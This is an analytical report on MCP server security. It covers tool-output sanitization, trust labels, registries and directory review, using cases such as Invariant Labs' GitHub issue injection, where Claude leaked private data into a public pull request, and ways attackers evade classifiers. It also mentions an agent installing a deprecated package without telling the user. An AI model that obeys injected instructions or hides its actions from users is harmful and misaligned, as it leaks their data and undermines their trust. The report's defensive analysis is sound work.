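Separate scopes at least limit the harm. If the user had granted only `files:read`, the server would have refused to overwrite anything. The agent could still have read a confidential document and sent its contents elsewhere through another vendor's tool.

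## Can a vendor guarantee that tool output is safe?

The storage company in the last example checked every token correctly, yet its server still delivered a stranger's instruction to the model. Under the specification, servers must "sanitize tool outputs", which seems to cover this case, but the specification doesn't define what a server should remove or how anyone could check that it has. Clients have a weaker duty. They "should" validate results before passing them to the model, which is hard when a result is ordinary prose.

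### Cleaning text for a browser and for a model

Web developers have sanitized text for decades. A browser runs whatever follows the tag `<script>` as a program, so websites replace the character `<` in visitors' comments with the code `&lt;`. The browser displays this code as `<`, so the comment looks the same to readers, but never treats it as the start of a tag. This method works for every possible comment because the browser's grammar is fixed and public.

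Natural language has no such character to replace. The same sentence can be an attack in one task and the answer in another. If a user asks an agent what the landlord wants, the landlord's email may consist entirely of instructions, such as "pay by Friday and send the receipt to this address." A server that removed them would make the email useless. To clean the text without damaging it, the server would have to determine who each sentence is addressed to and whether the user would want the agent to act on it. The server doesn't normally have the user's request, so it can judge this less well than the model, which also sometimes gets it wrong.

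The rule is therefore precise only about things a program can recognise. A server can reliably remove invisible characters, limit a result's length or leave out a field that holds passwords. For the meaning of text written by a stranger, "must sanitize" can only require effort, so two vendors could both claim to comply after doing very different amounts of work.

### Text the vendor writes and text it relays

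A vendor writes the field names and status messages in a result, so it can make the same firm promises about them as about its tool definitions. Issues, emails, web pages and database entries are relayed content, which the vendor passes on but did not write.

A single result usually contains both. For an issue (a bug report or request) in a public GitHub repository, the parts have different authors:

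| Part of the result | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Issue number, date, open or closed | GitHub's software |
| Author's username | The author, within GitHub's limits on length and characters |
| Title and text | The author, who can be anyone with an account |
| Comments | Anyone with an account, unless the maintainers restrict the discussion |

Error messages can also relay outside content. The vendor writes a message like "No forecast available", but an error that quotes another service's reply includes text from that service. Tool results can also contain images and audio, and a filter that reads only text will miss an instruction that a stranger has put in a picture.

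### The GitHub issue demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through a non-malicious server. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. On the public repository, they filed an issue containing instructions for an AI agent, as any stranger could.

Acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop with GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the public repository's open issues. The model read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but many users allow all calls.

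GitHub's server returned the issue as written, which is what the user had asked for. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub alone couldn't solve the problem by changing the server.

The demonstration is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work today. Invariant Labs didn't report how many attempts failed, here or in its earlier demonstrations, and the model is a year and a half old. The company's conclusion about the server doesn't depend on the success rate, though. GitHub's server could have prevented the leak by withholding every issue written by a stranger, but then it wouldn't have shown the user all the open issues.

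### Removing hidden text

GitHub has since made its server clean the text of issues and pull requests by default. According to GitHub's December announcement (2025), the server removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in Markdown. In GitHub's example, the source of a code block contains a hidden request to list the user's private repositories, and the server passes on only the visible line of code.

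This cleaning is the nearest equivalent to what web developers do. It follows exact rules and removes only content that readers could not see. A maintainer who reads an issue on the website can also be more confident that the model will receive the same words. But the cleaning does not remove visible instructions.

GitHub's announcement doesn't give the number of attacks the cleaning prevents. It may prevent few attacks on recent models. Instructions in invisible characters never succeeded in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, though they put the instructions in tool descriptions, not in tool results.

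### Filtering by author

GitHub's server can check who wrote something and what rights that person has, but no server can check what the writer intended. In lockdown mode, which users have to switch on, GitHub's server returns content from a public repository only if the content's author has push access, meaning permission to change the code. If the agent requests an issue written by someone without push access, it gets an error. The server also leaves comments by people without push access out of discussions.

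The lookup of an author's permissions can fail. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a trial with two issues from a repository that the tester didn't help to run. The server blocked the first, by an apparent outsider, as expected. It also blocked the second, which was probably by a maintainer, because the tester's token didn't let the server check the author's permissions. Withholding the text was the safe way to fail, but it makes the mode unsuitable for reading other people's projects.

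GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents automatically on repositories, has a finer filter. A gateway between the agent and GitHub's server gives each item one of these levels, as GitHub documents:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and code on the main branch, whoever wrote it |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories |
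| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, such as content from users with no link to the project |

For public repositories, the agent receives only approved and merged content unless the maintainers choose another level. They can also raise a stranger's issue to "approved" by adding a label.

The filter is least useful when the task is to read what strangers write. GitHub says maintainers can turn lockdown mode off for jobs such as sorting new issues and detecting spam, if other safety controls are in place. A mail server could likewise limit an agent to messages from colleagues, but much of the mail that people want help with comes from outside.

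Trusted people can also pass on untrusted text. An employee may paste a customer's email into an issue, and the gateway then treats it as the employee's. If a private repository collects customer complaints automatically, all of them count as approved. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets the maintainer's level.

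### Typed results and less free text

A vendor can also leave less room for instructions by publishing an output schema, a formal definition of what a tool returns. The specification's example is a weather tool that returns temperature and humidity as numbers and conditions as text. If a vendor publishes a schema, the tool's structured results must conform to it, and clients should check that they do.

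A field that accepts only numbers can't hold a sentence. The text field for conditions can, but the vendor could limit it to a fixed list, such as "sunny", "cloudy" and "rain". Then a stranger who controlled one of the weather stations could still report a false temperature, but couldn't give the agent an instruction.

The schema covers only the structured version of a result. A server should also return the same data as plain text for compatibility with older clients. If the host validates the structured version but gives the model the text, the check helps only when the two match.

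Many tasks don't need free text. A tool that counts the open issues about login problems can return a number, and a tool that lists them can leave out each issue's text until the agent requests it. But if the user wants to know what an issue or email says, the tool has to return free text.

One way around this is to let a second model read the prose. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a "quarantined" model that reads untrusted text for the main one and can be restricted to answers in a fixed format. If the main model needed the date of a meeting from an email, for example, it would receive only a date. The email's author could still trick the quarantined model into giving the wrong date, but a date field can't hold a request to forward the user's files. The host usually has to arrange this, because it decides what the main model reads.

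### Warnings and classifiers

Supabase, which hosts databases, has tried to protect the model while still giving it the full text. Researchers at General Analysis had shown that instructions in a database field could make a developer's agent copy private data into another field that the attacker could read. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how the company responded by wrapping each query result in a warning not to follow commands inside it, and by experimenting with using language models to identify dangerous content.

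Supabase had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to trick, to make sure they didn't fall for the attack. It still concluded that the two measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", without giving figures. A warning works only if the model gives it more weight than the attacker's text. Supabase's server is open source, so an attacker can read the warning and write a database entry that appears to end the quoted result and continue with text from the developer.

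The company now advises developers never to connect agents to production data, the live data of real customers. A test database with invented customers has no real records to leak. This is good advice for building software, but it doesn't help a vendor whose tool exists to read a user's mail.

Attackers can evade classifiers by changing their wording. GitHub Next notes that they rephrase instructions, split them across several fields or surround them with harmless text. A vendor can make the filter stricter, but it will then block more legitimate messages. Invariant Labs reports that many ready-made detectors failed to catch its GitHub attack, though it doesn't name the detectors.

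### What a 99% detection rate means

Suppose a mail vendor's classifier catches 99% of the attacks in a test collection and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Its customers' agents read 100,000 messages a month, and 10 of these are attacks. If the attacks resemble the test collection, the classifier will on average produce:

Attacks caught: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

Harmless messages flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

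Only about one flagged message in a hundred is an attack. If the server withholds everything it flags, users lose about 1,000 legitimate messages a month. If it prompts users to review each flagged message instead, they will soon learn that the warning is nearly always wrong.

However, real attacks may be worded differently from those in the test collection. Suppose the collection contains 1,000 attacks, 990 that use familiar commands and 10 that are worded like company policy. A classifier that catches all of the 990 and none of the 10 has a detection rate of 99%, but an attacker who uses only the policy wording gets through every time.

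If *p(x)* is the share of the test collection that consists of text *x*, and *d(x)* is the chance that the classifier detects that text, the advertised rate is the average:

Σ *p(x)* *d(x)*

The attacker chooses *x*, so a guarantee would have to rest on the lowest *d(x)* among all the texts that could steer the model. Nobody can list all those texts or work out the lowest value from the average.

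Even blind guessing works if the attacker can keep trying. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of 100 wordings succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 wordings, it is about 95%. Attackers can do better by learning from each failure. If they have a copy of the classifier, they can find a wording that works before they send anything.

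A classifier is still useful against copied attacks, which require no skill. The vendor can also suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger it, which makes guessing slower and more expensive. Even if a message gets past the classifier, the attack fails unless the model follows it. But an advertised figure of 99% describes results on the vendor's test collection and doesn't put an upper limit on the risk from a determined attacker.

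### Labels of origin

A vendor can often tell where text came from even when it can't tell whether the text is harmful. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label the results of GitHub's server by origin. Content from public repositories gets the labels "public" and "untrusted", and content from private ones gets "private" and "trusted". Users have to turn the labels on in the server's configuration.

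The labels are sent in a metadata field that the host's ordinary code can read. This code tracks what has entered the model's context and checks each tool call against a policy before running it. According to the documentation of *ifc*, the package that defines the labels, a separate service handles enforcement.

Microsoft applies this to the GitHub attack. The agent's context becomes untrusted when it reads the stranger's issue, and also private when it opens a private repository. The host's policy forbids public posts from a context that is both, so the host blocks the pull request regardless of what the model decides. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can continue without interruption.

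Labels can also list who may read something. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and then one from Marco, who isn't allowed to know them. Any reply the agent writes may draw on both emails, so only people who could read both may receive it:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without approval. In this example, the policy would have prevented a leak even though nobody attacked the agent.

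Unlike a classifier, this method doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't defeat it. But it works only if the host enforces the labels. Microsoft says that support in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, is experimental and limited to selected tools from GitHub's own server. Microsoft also offers labels and checks of this kind as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its library for building agents.

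GitHub's labels are also coarse. Each one covers a whole result, and a private repository counts as trusted even if it contains complaints copied from customers. A host can't tell from the label alone whether a dishonest vendor has marked its own malicious text "trusted".

### Hints and contracts

Annotations are an older and simpler kind of label, which vendors attach to the tool instead of the result. The protocol had four that describe a tool's behaviour when Model Context Protocol reviewed them in March 2026:

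| Annotation | What it means if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True | Examine the output for untrusted content |

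The default annotation values describe the riskiest case, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that could destroy data and return text written by strangers. Clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

Of the four, `openWorldHint` matters most for output. A calculator can set it to false, but a weather tool that relays reports from the public should leave it true. An internal ticket system is a less clear case. A company might regard it as closed because only employees can log in, although the tickets contain text from customers. The maintainers advise treating anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

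The March post distinguishes a hint from a contract. A hint helps a client make a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. A contract has to be true, so something other than the server's statement must enforce it. The post assigns that enforcement to the authorization layer, the transport or the environment where the tool runs. For example, a deployer that needs to be certain a tool can't send data out should block the tool's network access, regardless of its annotations.

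Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. One answer is that a company can trust annotations on servers it runs itself. According to the post, however, most clients trust any installed server, so they give an unknown vendor's hints the same weight as the company's own.

Microsoft suggests building policies on tool annotations, which would treat hints as guarantees. Under its proposal, a host could always allow read-only tools that don't deal with the outside world, and have users review calls to destructive ones. This would save vendors from writing detailed policies. But a tool with a false `readOnlyHint` would then run without any check, so the approach suits only servers that the deployer already trusts. Even accurate annotations don't make the model better at resisting malicious instructions in the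 text that a tool returns.

### SEP-1913, the trust and sensitivity proposal

An annotation on a tool is the same for every call, but a tool that reads issues may return a maintainer's note on one call and a stranger's on the next. SEP-1913, a proposed change to the specification, would let servers label each result. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote the proposal based on gaps their companies had found while running MCP in production.

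In November 2025, Morrow summarized the proposal on the page of a related one, Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*. The summarized proposal includes labels for private data, sensitive data, outside content and suspected malicious activity, and a record of the source. Each item in a list of search results could have its own labels. The proposal also has rules for keeping the labels attached as an agent moves data from one tool to another.

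Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the April 2026 founding document of the group that discusses such proposals, still listed SEP-1913 as a draft. The group can only make recommendations, and one of its open questions is whether tool responses should have annotations at all. The protocol's July 2026 revision lets servers annotate a result's content, but only with its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed.

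Vendors can already put labels in general metadata fields, as GitHub does, but a client that doesn't support a label will ignore it. A common standard would let a vendor use the same labels for every host. It wouldn't guarantee that the labels are accurate, so it would mainly help honest vendors that relay text from strangers.

### Who should deal with unsafe output?

People who want vendors to clean their output can point out that the specification says they "must". Vendors also have information that a host may not have if it receives only a block of text. GitHub, for example, knows who wrote each comment and which characters its website hides. A vendor can also fix a problem once for all its users, whereas hosts differ widely in what they check.

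The opposing view is that only the host can contain the danger, because it has the user's request and all the connected tools, and can stop a call before it happens. GitHub Agentic Workflows follows this approach. In case an attacker takes control of the agent, it runs the agent in a container behind a firewall and uses a separate component to write to GitHub. That component can limit the agent's changes and remove secrets from them. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the isolation holds even if an attacker runs code inside a compromised component, but this describes the design and isn't a test result.

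A server can limit the damage too. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote server checks what agents send to public repositories and by default blocks calls that contain secrets, such as passwords and keys. This can stop an agent from publishing a key after a prompt injection. It probably wouldn't have stopped the leak in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because the leaked information, such as a salary and a plan to move abroad, doesn't look like a password or key.

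The second view is right about guarantees. A vendor can guarantee its own wording, the format of its results and the removal of hidden characters, and it can label relayed content truthfully. But it can't guarantee that text written by strangers won't steer the model, because the vendor doesn't choose the model and can't observe the session. Vendors still have to label that text, because a host can't enforce a rule about strangers' text without a way to identify it.

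Containment by the host can also interfere with legitimate work. A support agent may need to read a customer's complaint, look up private account details and then send a reply. Because this combines untrusted text, private data and an outgoing message, a strict policy will block the reply or require an employee to approve it. Controls on tool calls also don't ensure that the agent's answers are true. If a web page falsely claims that a product has passed a safety test, the agent may repeat the claim in its summary without making any call that the host could block.

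## Who checks servers before users install them?

Few users can read a server's code or test what it returns, so most rely on checks that someone else has already made. Those checks vary with how the user got the server.

### From publication to installation

Suppose the weather vendor publishes its server as a package on npm, which runs its own security scans. The vendor then adds an entry to the official MCP registry, which checks that the vendor controls both the name on the entry and the package it points to. Other catalogues, called aggregators, copy new entries from the registry. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* advises them to do this about once an hour.

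Some aggregators publish the entry as it is, while others add ratings or security checks. The maker of an AI product may review the server for its own directory, and in a company an administrator may have to approve it. The user makes the last check when the host asks for permission to install the server.

But a server doesn't have to go through this process. A user can paste a remote server's address into the host, or copy a local server's code from GitHub and run it. Claude labels a server added by address a custom connector, and Anthropic doesn't review it. Custom and listed connectors use the same technology, so Anthropic's review affects which servers people find in Claude but not which ones they can connect.

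If the vendor runs the weather server remotely, there is usually no package for npm to scan, and a reviewer can test the tools but not read the code behind them.

### What the official registry checks

The MCP registry launched in September 2025 as a place where vendors publish information about their own servers for other catalogues to use (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each entry has the server's name, a short description, and the location of its package or its remote address, but the registry doesn't host the software itself. *The MCP Registry* (Lebedel) counts just over 23,700 servers, including only the latest version of each. The tally of 78,140 listings mentioned earlier may be so much higher because it counts versions separately.

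The name a vendor can give an entry depends on which account or domain it can prove it controls. To publish under a name that begins with `io.github` and a username, the vendor logs in to that GitHub account. To use a name based on a company's domain, the vendor adds a record to the domain's DNS settings, which only someone who controls the domain can do.

The vendor also has to prove that it owns the package. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* explains that the vendor does this by writing the server's registry name into the package itself, for example in a field of an npm package's `package.json` file or in a label on a container image. An outsider can't edit the weather vendor's package, and so can't list it under another name.

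Neither proof shows that the vendor is connected to the product the server is named after. The engineer who published `postmark-mcp` controlled the npm package and could have opened a GitHub account, so the server could have passed both checks. But its registry name would then have contained the engineer's username instead of Postmark's domain, and a careful user might have noticed.

Once a vendor publishes a version, its metadata stays fixed, and the vendor must publish a new version to correct it. This gives other catalogues a stable record of what the vendor advertised. For a remote server, that record doesn't cover what the operator runs at the listed address.

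The registry doesn't scan code. According to Model Context Protocol, it leaves this to package registries such as npm and to the aggregators.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* limits removal to illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. Buggy servers and servers with known security vulnerabilities stay. The maintainers have little capacity for moderation, so the policy advises anyone who uses the data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". When they remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted but normally leave the metadata available, and each aggregator decides whether to drop its own copy.

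There is a reasonable case for keeping vulnerable servers listed, since the vendor may fix the fault in the next version and deleting the entry wouldn't remove the server from machines where it is already installed. But someone who finds the server in a catalogue gets no warning unless the aggregator adds one.

The registry still appears to be in preview. In July 2026, its documentation included a warning that breaking changes or data resets could occur before general availability. In May 2026, Model Context Protocol's charter for the group that runs the registry listed a general release of the registry's programming interface as an idea with no target date.

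### How the selected directories admit servers

Anthropic has a directory for Claude, and OpenAI has one for both ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. GitHub (2025) opened a registry with a curated selection. Docker has a catalogue of more than 300 servers, and Microsoft certifies servers for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stacklok's *Registry criteria* sets the rules for an independent directory that comes with ToolHive, the company's software for running MCP servers.

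| Catalogue | Identity check | Review before listing |
|---|---|---|
| Official registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain, and of the package | No review of code |
| Anthropic | Company and contact details; no proof of domain ownership | Automated policy scan; for the "Verified" label, a test of each tool |
| OpenAI | Verified person or business; proof of control over the server's domain | Automated scans; review team with test cases |
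| GitHub | Same proofs as the official registry | GitHub selects from vendors who apply by email |
| Docker | Label for known publishers | AI agents and people review the code of local servers |
| Microsoft (certification) | Verified business that owns or controls the server's address | Automated checks; reviewers test each tool |
| Stacklok | Signed provenance of the software | Source code must be open; criteria include pinned dependencies |

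The word "verified" means different things in different catalogues. In Claude, Anthropic uses it for connectors whose tools the company has tested for quality and compatibility. According to its *Submit a Server* page, the independent catalogue mcp.directory gives a verified badge to a vendor that claims an existing entry. It collects a server's details from GitHub automatically and aims to publish them within 24 hours.

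Most servers submitted to Anthropic get only an automated scan at first. Anthropic then lists the server as a "Community" connector and may select it for closer review if an automated assessment finds it highly useful to Claude users. This focuses reviewers' time on connectors that benefit many people, but a new connector with few users may never get a functional test. Claude can still suggest it in a conversation, as it can any listed connector. Before a user connects it, Claude shows a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth.

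A functional test can show that a weather tool returns a forecast, but the same tool could also send each location to an advertiser. In July, Anthropic's *Connectors directory* still described Verified connectors as reviewed for security, among other things. Its current wording is that verification "isn't a security audit", which describes a functional test more accurately.

The written rules cover more than the tests do. Anthropic forbids vendors from hiding instructions, writing descriptions that interfere with other vendors' tools, or using descriptions to tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. A vendor who followed these rules couldn't carry out the poisoning and shadowing attacks that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Developers must also confirm that they own or control every service address their software connects to, although the directory doesn't require proof of domain ownership.

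Annotations are especially important here because Claude can run tools annotated as read-only without asking the user each time. The submission portal automatically flags missing annotations, which account for 30% of rejections according to an Anthropic help page. Someone still has to examine what a tool does to find out whether its annotations are true.

OpenAI asks for more evidence before publication. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* requires the vendor to prove control of the server's domain by placing a token at a web address that OpenAI specifies. The vendor must also supply a test account, a video, five requests that the tools should handle and three that they should not. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* exclude plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. That rule would probably have kept out a server like `postmark-mcp`, regardless of what its code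 did.

Microsoft's gallery of federated connectors is stricter still. A vendor needs a signed legal agreement and an existing relationship with Microsoft's business development staff, and each customer's administrator then has to approve the connector. Microsoft enables only tools that search and fetch, so an agent cannot change anything through the connector, although a document it fetches can still contain a prompt injection.

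### What happens after listing

The rules for later changes matter as much as the rules for admission:

| Catalogue | Review after changes | Are reviewed definitions frozen? | Removal | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official registry | No code review | No; it doesn't store them | Illegal content, malware, spam, broken servers | "Minimal-to-no moderation" |
| Anthropic | Tool changes need no resubmission; policy mentions ongoing reviews | No | Connectors that break the rules or work unreliably | "Isn't a security audit" |
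| OpenAI | Daily automated scans | Yes, until a changed definition passes | At any time and for any reason | Keeps no copy of the server's code |
| GitHub | Updates arrive automatically from the official registry | No | No rule in its guide | None in its guide |
| Docker | Review of each code update to local servers | Code pinned for local servers; not for remote ones | No rule in its FAQ | "Best-effort" |
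| Microsoft (certification) | Resubmission for new tools or significant changes; monitoring | No, but the vendor must keep to the certified definition | "Corrective action" | Certification remains an ongoing duty of the vendor |

OpenAI has changed its process since it told jbrodriguez to submit a new version for an edited description. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, an automated scan now compares the server's tools with the published definitions. ChatGPT receives a new or changed definition once it passes the checks, and uses the old one until then. A deleted tool disappears as soon as a scan detects the deletion.

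The model receives OpenAI's stored copy of the definitions, so a vendor can't show reviewers one definition and users another. Corrections also reach users without waiting for a human reviewer, but a malicious definition that gets past the automated check can go live without anyone having read it. As under the old rules, the stored copy covers only the definitions, not the vendor's code. A vendor can't move the server to another host through an ordinary update.

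Anthropic reviews plugins and connectors differently. A plugin is a package of files, and Anthropic scans every new version before publishing it. Until then, users keep getting the previous version. Local servers can now enter the directory only as part of a plugin, but the scan may miss a server's own code if the plugin contains only a command that downloads it from elsewhere. For connectors, Anthropic stated in July that there was no scheduled re-review. The directory policy mentions ongoing reviews, but not how often they happen.

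Docker has the most thorough published process for checking code. Every night, a program looks for new commits in the source repositories of its local servers and proposes an update for each. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, examine what changed. Because the code under review could contain a prompt injection aimed at them, Docker runs the agents without direct internet access, gives them a read-only copy and keeps its keys outside their container. A critical finding blocks the update. A high or medium finding produces only a warning, so the outcome depends on the people who read the reports.

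Docker also builds local servers itself from the commit it has reviewed, so a backdoor that is only in the npm package never gets into Docker's build. Reviewers have a chance of seeing a backdoor in the repository. When Docker described the process in December 2025, the agents had found security-relevant mistakes but nothing malicious, so the process hadn't yet faced a real attack. Docker's *MCP Toolkit FAQs* acknowledge that its security measures are not exhaustive.

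### OX Security's survey of 15,465 servers

In October 2026, OX Security, which sells security products, published a survey of 15,465 servers from five registries. An OX employee summarises the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) and concludes that the marketplaces have "no guardrails and no review".

Many of the servers shared a host, and the survey reduced them to 5,095 hostnames:

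| Finding | Share of hostnames | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 15.6% | 795 |
| Name no longer leads to any machine | 2.3% | 117 |
| Traffic passes through a consumer tunnelling service | 0.45% | 23 |

One hostname can belong to a single server or to a platform with thousands, so these figures aren't shares of servers. Location abroad is a poor sign of danger. Only 37 of the hostnames were in China or Russia, and a German company may well prefer a server in Frankfurt to one in Virginia. The tunnelling services are more worrying, because they probably mean a listed server runs on somebody's personal computer.

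Six servers were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent that still had the old address. If the server's registry name used the same domain, the buyer could presumably also pass the official registry's domain check, since that check establishes who controls the domain now.

The survey doesn't support a claim about all marketplaces, because the article doesn't name the five registries and the directories of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all have some form of review. The survey's conclusion fits open catalogues much better than it fits those directories. The summary doesn't report how many of the servers were malicious.

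### Three cases from late 2026

The security firm Apiiro found fake MCP servers on GitHub that posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), users copied the code from GitHub and connected it to an agent, so no directory or package registry had a chance to check it. On Windows, the malware started as soon as the agent launched the server, before an approval prompt for the first tool call could have stopped it.

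When a user copied a cryptocurrency address, one part of the malware replaced it with one of 23 built-in addresses. Those addresses had received about $49,900, though that total isn't a measure of victims' losses.

The attackers manipulated GitHub's search to bring users to their servers. One of their repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might make. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like products of an account farm. A bot had written nearly all the code changes, which made the projects look active. GitHub recommends stars as one way to judge a server, along with the verified status of the organisation behind it, which is much harder to fake.

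In November, an attacker got a malicious extension for Claude Code into Cursor's marketplace. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that it gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a connection that the attacker could use to get back in. It was an editor extension, not an MCP server, but both can run code with the user's permissions. Even users who only installed extensions from a well-known product's marketplace could have installed it.

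In the third case, which involved no attacker, developers asked coding agents to set up an MCP server, and the agents sometimes installed one that its maintainers had abandoned. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes an investigation of this by Glow Labs, a security company's research team. In one example, the agent chose an old Anthropic reference server, which had apparently been in its training data, over GitHub's official server.

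Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an abandoned server had already appeared. The agent seems to have supplied the server's name from memory in 98% of them, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents choose abandoned servers. The abandoned packages Glow Labs counted have been downloaded over 17.3 million times since July 2025, though automated systems account for an unknown share of those downloads.

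Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the reference servers. The worst was in a server for controlling a web browser. A prompt injection could make the agent use the server to start another program and run any command, even though the developer had approved only browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and wouldn't fix it. Nobody has yet seen an attack that uses the flaw.

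Looking up a package before installing it doesn't always help. In one session, npm's response to a coding agent's lookup included a deprecation notice, but the agent installed the package anyway without telling the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that the programs that run coding agents could refuse to install deprecated packages, but each program's maker would have to add the check.

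### Allowlists and private registries

A company can block every server that it hasn't approved. To do this with GitHub, an administrator sets up an internal registry that uses the same programming interface as the official MCP registry, adds the approved servers and enters the registry's address in the company's GitHub settings. When a developer tries to install a server in Visual Studio Code, the editor checks the internal registry and blocks the server if it isn't listed.

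The official registry doesn't accept servers that only a company's own staff can reach, so internal tools also belong in a private registry. Microsoft offers Azure API Center as a private registry, and administrators can add partner servers to it from a curated list. Docker's custom catalogues can restrict which server versions employees use. They can also limit which servers an agent can find during a conversation, so that it might search 20 approved servers instead of the full catalogue.

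On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner normally adds a connector before members can connect their accounts. Members on Team plans can request one.

An allowlist would have helped in the GitHub example from Glow Labs, because the editor would have refused the abandoned package wherever the agent got the name. But an allowlist works only in programs that enforce it, so one in Visual Studio Code doesn't protect a developer who runs the fake Lighter server through another agent. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents, has a similar gap. Its new catalogue view shows only connectors that Microsoft has validated, but Microsoft says developers who configure connectors in code can use unvalidated ones too.

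The allowlist also records which servers a company has approved, but it doesn't help the company judge them. GitHub's example of an internal registry gives each server a name and a version number, but a remote server's code can change while both stay the same. A company that copies a popular directory into its allowlist is relying mostly on that directory's checks.

### Should review come before listing?

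Open publication lets an unknown programmer offer a useful server without asking an AI company's permission. Directories that select their entries exclude much of this work. Microsoft doesn't accept direct submissions from independent publishers who don't own the underlying service, and OpenAI rejects unofficial connectors. Ben Schoepke's server for Ableton Live would have difficulty getting listed under such rules, although it solved a problem for its author.

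Some admission rules also have little to do with whether a server is safe to connect. OpenAI doesn't let plugins sell digital subscriptions, for example, and Anthropic doesn't accept connectors whose main purpose is to generate images. If every server needed a directory's approval, these companies' commercial and product decisions would determine what agents could do.

Reviewing everything would also take a great deal of work. If one review took two hours, a single pass through the official registry would need:

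23,700 × 2 = 47,400 hours, or about 26 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year.

Many servers would have changed before the review was finished. Automated scans need far fewer resources, but a scan that reliably detects malware can still miss an instruction worded like a company policy.

The weakness of open publication is that each party can assume another has checked a server. The official registry relies on package registries and directories to check servers. GitHub's registry takes updates from the official registry automatically, so a new version of a selected server can appear there without anyone at GitHub having looked at it. Users who see that version may reasonably think GitHub has checked it.

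Review before listing prevents some harm. An identity check and a ban on unofficial connectors would stop many impersonators, and a code review like Docker's might catch a backdoor. Review matters most when an AI product recommends a server or lets its tools run without confirmation, because the user has the least reason to investigate. An open registry can accept nearly anyone as long as hosts don't treat its entries as approved. Under Anthropic's current rules, however, Claude can recommend a connector that has passed only an automated scan, and a review before recommendation would be worth the delay.

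In November 2026, users of Anthropic's browser server needed the host or a directory to check that somebody still maintained it. No earlier admission review would have solved the problem of the abandoned servers. Anthropic's server would probably have passed an identity check easily, since Anthropic created MCP.

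## How reliable are security scanners and scores?

Some servers, such as Anthropic's "Community" connectors, enter a directory after only an automated scan, and some catalogues turn scan results into a grade. The value of a good result depends on which parts of the server were scanned and how often the scanner is wrong.

### What scanners examine

| Part examined | What a scan of the weather server might find | What it can miss |
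|---|---|---|
| Source code | A line that puts the location into a system command unchecked | Everything, if the code is private |
| Dependencies | A library version with a published vulnerability | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Tool definitions | A rule about outgoing emails | What the code does |
| Live behaviour | An odd location makes the tool return a private file | Anything the test calls don't trigger |

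Many scanners cover more than one of these. Cisco's open-source *MCP Scanner* can read source code, connect to a running server or check a saved copy of its definitions. Snyk's *Agent Scan* runs checks on the user's machine and also sends tool names and descriptions to a remote service.

A scanner has to start a local server to get definitions directly from it, and this runs the server's code, even if the code is malicious. Snyk's program therefore asks for consent first. The fake exchange servers that Apiiro found launched their malware at startup, so scanning one this way on an ordinary Windows machine would probably have infected the machine. Running the scanner on a disposable machine is safer.

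### How a scanner reaches a verdict

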